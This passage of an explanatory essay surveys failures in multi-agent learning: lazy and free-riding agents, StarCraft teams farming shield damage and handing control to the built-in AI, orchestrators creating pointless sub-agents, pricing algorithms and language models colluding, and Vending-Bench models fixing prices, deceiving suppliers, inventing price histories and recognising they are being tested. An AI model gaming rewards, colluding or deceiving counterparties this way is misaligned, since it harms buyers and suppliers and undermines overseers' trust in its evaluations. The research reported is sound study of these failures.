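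The other agent's learning speed also affects whether a LOLA agent learns to return cooperation. In the worked example, halving the other agent's step size to 0.05, with incentives unchanged, halves the extra term to 0.375. That no longer outweighs the naive slope of −0.5, so the LOLA agent becomes less likely to return cooperation.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the genetic version scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but the reinforcement-learning version roughly tied with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. The claim that M-FOS can exploit LOLA therefore depends on one of the two training methods. M-FOS's results also depended on its first policy. In Chicken, it averaged −0.94 against LOLA when that policy was random and 0.5 when it could choose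 the policy.

The researchers also decided what the agents could do. Perolat and colleagues' agents resolved their overharvesting by removing one another because they had a beam that could do this and no way to negotiate. Human communities with the same problem bargain, build consensus and appeal to local officials. The experiment shows that agents can find a remedy by trial and error without any of this, but the remedy they found depended partly on the actions available to them.

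Hughes and colleagues decided against giving every agent the group's total reward as a way to remove these conflicts, partly because it is harder to tell whose action earned a shared reward in larger groups.

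## Team rewards: free-riding and the farming of bonus points

Giving every agent the same team reward removes the conflict that led agents to overharvest, because no agent can gain at another's expense. But each agent then receives the reward whether or not it helped, so some can learn to do nothing. A team that is also given shaping rewards may collect these bonus points instead of finishing the task.

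### How a team member stops contributing

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of agents that shared one reward. The simplest way to train a pair is to treat it as a single agent, with one network that receives both agents' observations and chooses both actions. In their experiments, this method could produce one active agent and one "lazy" agent that contributed little.

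Laziness develops when one agent learns a useful policy before the other. The slower agent is still trying things at random, which gets in its partner's way and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages it from acting at all. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If one player scores from 30% of its shots and the other from 10%, each shot the weaker player takes in place of its partner lowers the team's expected score by 0.2 goals, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

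The lazy agent gains nothing from its laziness, unlike the fishing crews, which overfished because each crew profited from it. The agent would receive more reward if it learned to contribute, because the whole team would score more.

When agents are trained separately on the team reward and can observe only their immediate surroundings, an agent may also be rewarded for something its partner did out of view. Training then reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing at the time. The problem gets worse in larger teams, where most rewards come from other agents' actions.

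### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

One remedy is to give each agent a difference reward, which measures how much worse the team would have done without it. If G is the team's total, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Suppose three robots deliver parcels in a warehouse. In one hour, robot A delivers 6 and robot B delivers 4. The table shows what robot C would receive under each scheme:

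| What C does | Team reward | Team total without C | C's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Delivers 2 parcels | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Blocks A, which delivers 3 fewer | 7 | 10 | −3 |

When C stands still, A's difference reward is 6 and B's is 4.

The two schemes rank C's options in the same order. C cannot affect the total the team would have reached without it, so any action that raises its difference reward raises the team's total by the same amount. Unlike the team reward, the difference reward doesn't depend on the other agents' luck. If A delivers 10 parcels in a good hour and 2 in a bad one, the team reward could give C 14 for standing still in the good hour and 8 for delivering two parcels in the bad one. The difference reward would give C 0 in the good hour and 2 in the bad one.

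Difference rewards can also be zero for agents doing necessary work. If A and B both hold open a door that one of them could hold alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. Difference rewards are also difficult to use in practice because the designer must know what would have happened without each agent. Sunehag and colleagues note that this requires knowing the state of the whole system, which is often unavailable.

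They therefore had the agents' networks learn how to divide the credit. Each agent has its own estimate, Qᵢ, of the value of taking action aᵢ after observing hᵢ. Training adjusts the estimates so that their sum predicts the team's future reward:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Each estimate depends only on what one agent has observed and done, so it tends to reflect the rewards that this agent can affect, even though nobody labels which agent earned which reward. After training, each agent takes the action it estimates to be best, and together these choices also maximise the sum of the estimates.

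The researchers tested this method, called value decomposition, on seven tasks in small grid worlds, with ten training runs for each. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. An agent's own estimate rose just before it made a delivery, although the reward went to the whole team. Across the tasks, value decomposition did much better than training the pair as one agent or training each agent separately on the team reward.

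It did not always prevent laziness. When Fetch had only one narrow corridor, pairs of agents with separate networks still developed a lazy agent. Pairs that shared a network, with an extra input identifying each agent, learned the task perfectly. Sharing helps because anything one agent learns is also available to the other. Sharing worked less well in a game where one agent earned ten times as much per apple as its partner, so the two needed very different value estimates.

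### Language models that leave the work to a partner

Language models trained in pairs can also become lazy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined ReMA, an existing system in which two agents take turns working on a maths problem. The planner breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and the solver does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions, and only the final answer earns a reward. After training, the solver often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do almost all the work.

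To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages, so that the model ignored it, and checked how much this changed the model's predictions for the next message. A small change meant the blocked message had contributed little.

Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The pair's accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

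Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided the learning signal by the number of turns to stop long conversations from dominating. Each turn therefore had a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/4 in a four-turn one. If both ended in a correct answer, training reinforced each turn of the shorter conversation twice as strongly. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so this bias favored them.

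This explanation is incomplete. The researchers also argue that training penalises short conversations less when the answer is wrong, but the formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number increases penalties as well as rewards. The bias therefore favours laziness only if short conversations succeed often enough. Better evidence comes from putting the division back into the researchers' improved system, which lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 47.9% on one set of olympiad problems and from 62.5% to 55.0% on a set of competition problems.

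The improved system, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It removes the division by the number of turns.
- It rewards messages that influence the next message, averaging the estimate over similar messages from other attempts so that it depends less on exact wording.
- It lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again, because solvers in longer conversations tended to build on their own mistakes. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

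The table shows average accuracy on seven maths tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA pair | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR pair | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Before the changes, the pair did worse than a single agent. Afterwards the pair was clearly better on average, although with the larger model the single agent stayed slightly ahead on two of the seven tests. Some of the gains come from only a few problems. For example, the pair using the smaller model improved from 13.3% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question competition, by answering two more questions correctly.

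Rewarding influence also gives agents something new to exploit, because a confusing message can change the next message as much as a helpful one does. Dr. MAMR still rewards correct answers, which limits how much an agent could gain this way.

### When helping has a cost

The lazy agents described so far would have given up nothing by contributing. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied what happens when agents do have to give something up. The title refers to the economic idea that a worker who bears the full burden of an effort but receives only a share of the benefit may decide not to make it, even if the team as a whole would gain.

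In Malenfant's game, two language-model agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which option that is, by paying for a check and giving up a separate task worth 0.35 points. The partner can then post a warning.

In a controlled version, Malenfant scripted one agent's behaviour and varied the other's share, α, of a team success worth 1 point in total. If a check costs k, then checking changes the agent's own payoff by

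α − 0.35 − k

With k = 0.10, the team gains 0.55 points from the check, but the agent profits only if its share is more than 0.45. Malenfant measured how often models checked when their shares put them just below, at or just above the break-even point:

| Model | 0.05 points worse off | Break-even | 0.05 points better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
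| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

These models withheld help almost exactly when helping no longer raised their own payoff. Claude Fable 5, however, checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting its partner. Free-riding is therefore not inevitable when the incentives favour it. But the experiment only described the payoffs in the models' instructions and did not train the models on them.

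Dividing a team's reward among its agents tempts them to shirk. A company has to divide its revenue among its workers, but a reward in training is only a number, so a designer can avoid the problem by giving every agent the full value of the team's success. This makes it harder to learn which agents helped.

Malenfant also found that a team could succeed without its members helping each other. An optimisation program had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions to raise the game's overall score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the episodes used for optimisation, the unsafe option always had the highest displayed value. The new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best.

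When Malenfant removed this pattern, the optimised team's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under the original instructions. When he reversed the pattern, the optimised team's success rate fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original instructions. The experiment shows that optimisation can bypass the intended cooperation, but because Malenfant planted the pattern, it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

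His remedy, CREDIT, resembles a difference reward for a single action. It replays each episode with the same visible text but different unsafe options, and compares the result of checking with the best result possible without checking. A check earns credit only if it does better in every version. Agents given instructions optimised this way kept checking when the pattern changed. Muse Spark and Claude Opus then completed the whole process reliably, but smaller open models still often failed to use the warnings they received.

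### StarCraft teams that let their enemies recover

Even when every agent contributes, a team can pursue the wrong goal, as happened in a widely used test of teamwork based on the war game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up 14 small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in AI controls the other. The agents are meant to win as many battles as possible. The software can be set to reward only wins and losses, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from that signal as prohibitively hard in most of the battles. The default reward therefore includes points for damaging and killing enemies, as well as a bonus for winning.

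Some enemies have shields, which absorb damage before the enemy loses health and grow back if nobody attacks it for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the teams learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a weakened enemy's shields recover and then damaging them again, instead of killing the enemy.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose one enemy is left. Killing it now earns 50 points for damage plus a victory bonus B. The team can instead wait for the enemy's shields to recover, remove them for another 50 points, and repeat. Each cycle takes long enough for discounting to reduce the value of later rewards by 10%. Farming forever is then worth

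50 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 450

Winning immediately is better only if 50 + B is more than 450, so the bonus has to be more than 400. With a bonus of 200, winning is worth 250 and farming is worth 450. The required bonus changes with the situation:

| Situation | Value of farming forever | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 450 | More than 400 |
| Each cycle earns 100 points | 900 | More than 850 |
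| Discounting reduces value by 5% per cycle | 950 | More than 900 |
| 10% chance of losing the battle in each cycle, before earning its points | 213 | More than 163 |

The last row shows how a bonus that works at first can fail later. While the team still has a 10% chance of losing in each cycle, a bonus of 200 is enough to make winning the better choice. Once the team has learned to survive every cycle, 200 is only half the bonus needed. Testing the reward on an unskilled team would therefore not reveal the problem.

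If the battle has a time limit and later rewards are not discounted, even an enormous bonus for winning may not stop the farming. A team that can reliably finish off the enemy earns the most by farming until just before the deadline and then winning. A more dependable solution is to subtract points when shields recover, as potential-based shaping would, so that the team gains nothing from the cycle.

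The actual rewards left plenty of room for farming. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a simplified copy of the test, lists the original's default values as 1 point for each point of health or shields removed, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The software then scales these so that the intended maximum is 20. In one of the battles, three units called Stalkers face five called Zealots. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Before scaling, the intended maximum for this battle is

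5 × 150 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000

The team can therefore earn as much as the victory bonus by letting four Zealots recover their shields once and removing them again.

This battle may also make farming easy to discover. Zealots beat Stalkers at close range, and Samvelyan and colleagues designed the battle so that the Stalkers can win only if they keep retreating while they shoot, for at least 100 time steps. Retreating also gives the shields time to grow back.

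Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers patched the shield exploit, the agents found another. The agents left the area in which the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. Rewards rose, and the researchers believed training was going well until they watched the agents play. They then changed the software so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

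The order of these events is uncertain. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project and supplied the account of the second exploit, places that exploit in the first experiments, which had no shaping rewards. If he is right, it was not a response to the patch. It would also show that removing the bonus points does not remove every exploit, because handing control to a competent player is a good way to win. Even with the patch, the default reward still gives points for regrown shields in some cases, since *SMAClite* warns that recovery can push a team's total above 20.

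### Bonuses for managing other agents

Designers of language-model teams face the same choice between a reward that is too rare and bonuses that agents can farm. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. As *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, explains, the orchestrator's reward has three parts:

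r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first part, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator completes the whole task. The other two are bonuses weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

Moonshot added the parallel bonus to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Delegation is hard to learn because its results arrive late and depend on how well the sub-agents perform. An orchestrator can therefore converge on working alone before it learns to divide a task well. The bonus encourages it to try delegating by rewarding it for creating sub-agents.

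But an orchestrator can also collect this bonus by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and describes it as reward hacking. The third part of the reward, r_finish, is meant to prevent it by rewarding completed subtasks. This weakens the incentive to create pointless sub-agents, although an orchestrator might still collect the bonus by assigning trivial subtasks.

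Moonshot gradually reduced both weights to zero during training, as Bansal and colleagues did with their wrestlers' bonuses, so that eventually only task performance counted. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the bonuses fade too early, but it has more time to learn to farm them if they fade too late.

Moonshot also limited the time available in a way that rewards useful delegation. It measured time as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Suppose a task takes one agent 30 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it equally among three sub-agents, the count is 1 + 10 = 11. Creating seven more sub-agents with nothing to do leaves the count at 11. If one of the three sub-agents gets 28 steps of work and the others get one each, the count is 29, only one fewer than for a single agent.

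During this training only the orchestrator learned, and the sub-agents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot said it froze them because training all the agents together tends to be unstable, and because the final result does not show which agents did well. The orchestrator may ignore a sub-agent's mistake and answer correctly, or answer wrongly even though most of the sub-agents did good work. Rewarding every agent for the outcome would therefore reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good work.

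Freezing the sub-agents turns the problem into single-agent learning, as freezing the opponents did for the adversaries. It also prevents the sub-agents from learning to be lazy, but they cannot learn to work better with the orchestrator either. On tasks that required searching many sources, the team scored 79.0% on a measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast.

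### Other ways for language-model teams to exploit rewards

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works on training language-model teams and related topics. The survey lists five recurring failures, including free-riding and the pointless creation of sub-agents. It states that researchers have directly measured at least two of the five, but does not identify them. The table shows what supports each one:

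| Failure | What the agents do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | Create sub-agents that do no useful work | Reported by Moonshot |
| Free-riding | Contribute little and share the reward | Measured by Zhang and colleagues as a loss of influence |
| Communication padding | Write longer messages when a judge scores each message | Reported in systems where models debate |
| Tool-spam | Make unnecessary tool calls when each successful call earns a reward | Reported, with no measurement cited |
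| Verifier collusion | A model and its checker change together until the check means little | Reported, with no measurement cited |

Several remedies tie the bonus to the final result. Some systems reward a tool call only if the team also completes the task. The fix for models that guessed was similar, in that it rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. One debate system rewards agents for resolving their disagreement, regardless of how much they write.

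Zhang argues that each additional reward gives agents more to learn from, but also something else to exploit. In the survey, methods with many reward terms typically reported smaller improvements over their baselines than methods with few. The studies used different tasks and baselines, so Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis. Designers chose the weights by hand for every combined reward in the survey. Moonshot has not published its schedule for fading the bonuses, or enough other detail for outsiders to reproduce the training.

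Assigning credit becomes harder as teams get larger and work for longer. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 could coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. One reward at the end gives very little information about any single decision among thousands, even though one timely warning might have determined the result. Most of the academic methods in the survey were trained on tasks of about 100 steps or fewer, so they may assign credit less well in teams of this size than their results suggest.

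## Simulated markets and tax systems

A simulated market avoids the faulty bonuses and misplaced credit that misled the teams, because each seller's reward is its own profit, which is what its owner wants it to maximise. Any harm falls on the buyers, whom the simulation represents only as a formula for how much they buy at each price. No agent's reward counts the buyers' spending as a loss. If sellers that learn separately still end up charging high prices, the cause cannot be a mistake in any seller's reward.

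### Two sellers that learn to price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built such a market from a standard economic model. The share of potential buyers who choose seller i's product is

qᵢ = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / (Σⱼ e^((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ))

where pᵢ is the seller's price, aᵢ is the quality of its product, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. The last term stands for buying nothing. In the main version there are two sellers, both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to make, μ is 0.25 and a₀ is 0. A seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

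Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium when the sellers meet only once. The monopoly price, about 1.92, gives them the highest combined profit. For every 100 potential buyers, the formula gives these results:

| Prices | A sells | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 62 | 41 | 20 |

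The sellers therefore face a social dilemma, since each gains by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. This dilemma helps buyers. If both sellers move from the competitive to the monopoly price, they gain about 23 in total, while buyers lose about 39 by the usual measure of consumer benefit. Some of that loss comes from people who stop buying, as the number who don't buy rises from 6 to 27.

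Each seller used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It stored only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible states and 3,375 estimates to learn. This memory lets a seller react when its rival cuts its price. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers could not communicate and had no information about the demand formula.

At first they chose prices at random. The probability of a random choice then shrank steadily, to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million in the setting that the researchers studied most closely. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the outcome with the index

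Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) measures the profits of sellers that set prices by Q-learning, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Two sellers averaged 0.85, and the result ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.6 when a third seller entered and left the market at random, which was the largest effect the paper reported for any change to the market.

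### The forced price cut

High profits alone do not show how the sellers kept prices up, so Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning, forced one seller to undercut the other for one round, and then let both follow their learned policies again.

When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first seller also kept its price low instead of returning to 1.78 at once. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the first seller earned less discounted profit than if it had never cut its price, typically 3–4% less.

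Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Without punishment, a seller charging 1.78 against a rival charging 1.78 could earn more by cutting its price, and a better algorithm would do so. Punishment can make 1.78 the seller's best policy, as the folk theorem allows, in which case better algorithms would not bring the price down. It also matters that sellers return to high prices after punishing a cut, because a permanent price war would leave buyers with competitive prices.

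Calvano and colleagues also tested sellers for which punishment could not work. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the index fell to 0.16. Sellers with no memory earned little more than competitive profits. Rounding prices to the 15 available values could alone produce an index of about 0.12, so both groups were close to competing. The test without memory is the weaker one because those sellers had only 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375 and could learn each far more thoroughly.

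### Objections about time and exploration

The sellers learned very slowly. In one typical setting they needed 850,000 rounds, or 97 years if prices changed every hour. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise long before learning finished, and that a company could train its algorithm in a simulation first. But their own test showed a problem with training in advance. When they paired sellers from different sessions, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, though it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

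Faster algorithms answer part of the objection. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which deep Q-learning, the neural-network version that played Pong, reached high prices sooner, though with slightly lower final profits. However, it exploited an ordinary, slower Q-learner instead of colluding with it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms could learn collusive policies much faster in the same kind of market, but only in some runs. It also points out that sellers cannot learn collusion while they are choosing prices at random, because a random rival does not punish anyone, so the policy has to form as exploration fades.

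Whether Q-learners collude can depend on how much they explore. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all. Calvano and colleagues tried a wide range of settings, but exploration eventually died out in all of them, so their results do not settle whether more exploration would prevent collusion. The survey also notes that there is little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

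### Collusion or poor learning?

A more basic objection is that the sellers never learned how profitable undercutting would be. A Q-learning seller updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If a low price does badly once because the rival charged even less, the seller may avoid that price and never correct the estimate. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and others that trace high prices to this way of updating. The sellers in those simulations had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other.

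*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) simulates a financial market in which two traders know what an asset is worth. Large orders move the price against them, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading. Yet when one trader was forced to order more, the other did not react, and the first profited from the larger order. Random orders from other traders had made some aggressive orders look unprofitable, and the learners had stopped trying them. Learners trained to maximize only the current round's reward, which later punishment could not affect, held back even more.

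In the pricing market the rival does react, so the question is what the reaction means. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They reproduced the main result. A forced cut led the rival to lower its price in 99% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. They then froze the policies and ran further tests:

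| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs, much as it did after an undercut |
| Start from every possible pair of past prices | In 89% of pairs, all 225 states led back to the same price or cycle of prices |
| Pair a seller with a scripted rival that stays cooperative until undercut, then competes forever | 77% of sellers undercut it within four rounds |
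| Calculate the best possible policy against the frozen partner | It earned 17.5% more on average than the learned policy |
| Pair sellers from separate training runs | Average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the price war occurs because the two policies lead back to the same prices from almost any starting point, often by way of low prices, and not because the sellers are threatening to punish cheating. Calvano and colleagues had also found that prices in 92% of their sessions returned from every possible starting point, but they took this as a sign that cooperation was robust. They also observed that after a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further, which they thought made sense as punishment but not as a mechanical return.

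The best-response test is the strongest evidence against the original account. A seller that cuts its price once and then returns to its old policy loses money, but one that planned around its partner's reactions could do much better. About half of the original sessions had passed a check that each seller was playing a best response at the prices charged, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this check covered only one-step changes. Although their main training runs differed from the original in having a fixed limit of two million rounds, five pairs trained under the original stopping rule could still have gained 10.4%.

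The reactions therefore deter the simplest form of cheating but leave better forms profitable. Whether that counts as collusion depends on how strict the definition is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) recommends treating collusion as a narrower category within high algorithmic prices. Buyers pay the same in either case, but the remedies differ. Regulators could disrupt a habit specific to one pair of sellers by changing who competes with whom, at least until the new pairs have learned. But if a real threat of punishment kept the price high, regulators could not rely on better algorithms to bring it down.

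### Language models as sellers

Large language models need no training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) prompted two copies of GPT-4 to set prices in the same market, without training them. Each copy saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and it wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or what kind of competitor it faced.

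Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on seemingly harmless wording in the prompt. Sellers earned close to monopoly profits when the prompt repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other prompt mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and the average price was then 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

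A possible reason appears in the models' notes, where 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars were about avoiding one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the model's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the model's other notes, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

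Pricing agents' fear of a price war does not prove that any of them would start one. Fish and colleagues found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu point out that a seller concerned only with current profit would also match 29–44% of a rival's price cut. They therefore copied running markets, forced a cut in one copy and compared the two. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts, though other models wrote about price wars. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

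Some differences between sellers also weaken the effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of prompted models that both valued future profits kept prices high, and giving one seller a larger model made little difference. Pairing sellers that differed in other traits, such as patience, lowered prices. Language models can also restrain competition without setting the same high price. In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on, prompted models ran firms selling several products and divided the products between them, again without communicating.

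### What training adds

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which brings the evidence closer to the Q-learning experiments. Before training, their main model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned little. They trained copies of it against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself:

| Rival during training | Price the copies settled on | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the seller that cut |
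|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near competitive | None | No clear effect |
| A seller that copies its last price | Twice the cost | None | Gains |
| A seller that often undercuts unless a price war deters it | Twice the cost | Matches the cut | Loses, in four of nine runs |

The last two kinds of seller made almost identical profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level. The first had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, so it could not have kept its prices high against a rival willing to undercut it. The second had learned to match its rival's price because that was the best available response to a cheating rival it faced in training. When it played against a copy of itself, this habit happened to enforce collusion, but only weakly, since price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable.

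None of the language models discovered the price war that would have stopped the cheating rival, although it would have earned them more than matching the rival. They almost never tried a price war, and training can only reinforce actions that a model tries. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience. When the researchers inserted price wars into the training of their main model, it learned to use them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them.

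### Sellers that can write to each other

In these experiments the sellers could signal only through prices. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives prompted models a fuller business to run. A model has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine, and its score is its final bank balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

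Models soon began making open agreements on prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. In July 2026 Andon Labs published a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) reports that the models were paying $1.50 for a drink when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched that price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

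Agreeing by email is much closer to what competition law forbids among people than anything the Q-learners did. These agreements also proved fragile, because a promise does not protect against a one-cent price cut unless somebody is ready to respond.

Price-fixing has not steadily risen or fallen in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer price cartels than with earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to propose fixing prices, and in other simulations run by the company it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. By September, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations. No agent's score depended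 on the welfare of suppliers or buyers.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its environment as a simulation, recalled details from the paper describing it, and identified supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. Good conduct in the simulation is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would run a real shop.

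### Changing what sellers gain

A designer who controls the algorithms can change their rewards. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) adds a penalty to the Q-learning update and shows that a large enough penalty can bring the collusion index to zero. The right penalty size depends on the market, so the designer has to know roughly what competitive profits would be.

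Regulators can instead make high prices less profitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares fixed fines with damages that grow with the harm to buyers. In the market described above, each seller gains about 11 per round by moving from competition to monopoly pricing, so it recovers a single fine of 100 after nine rounds. Damages based on the overcharge keep growing as long as the high price lasts.

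Language models also respond to plain instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling the models not to collude lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of the product. These prices were below the competitive equilibrium, so the sellers earned less profit than they would have under ordinary competition. A company that writes its own prompt has little reason to include such an instruction.

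### Workers who time their income

Zheng and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2020) includes a learner meant to serve the public interest, whereas no learner in the pricing experiments acted for the buyers. This learner, a planner, sets tax rates and learns to maximise a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity. The simulated workers it taxes gather materials, trade and build, and learn to maximise the benefit they get from income after tax.

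The workers learned to game the tax by moving income between tax periods. Suppose, using invented rates, that the tax is 40% on the first 100 of income in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 50. If the rates were reversed, the worker would pay 20 by spreading the income evenly and 50 by bunching it into one year. Bunching therefore lowers the tax only where extra income is taxed at a lower rate.

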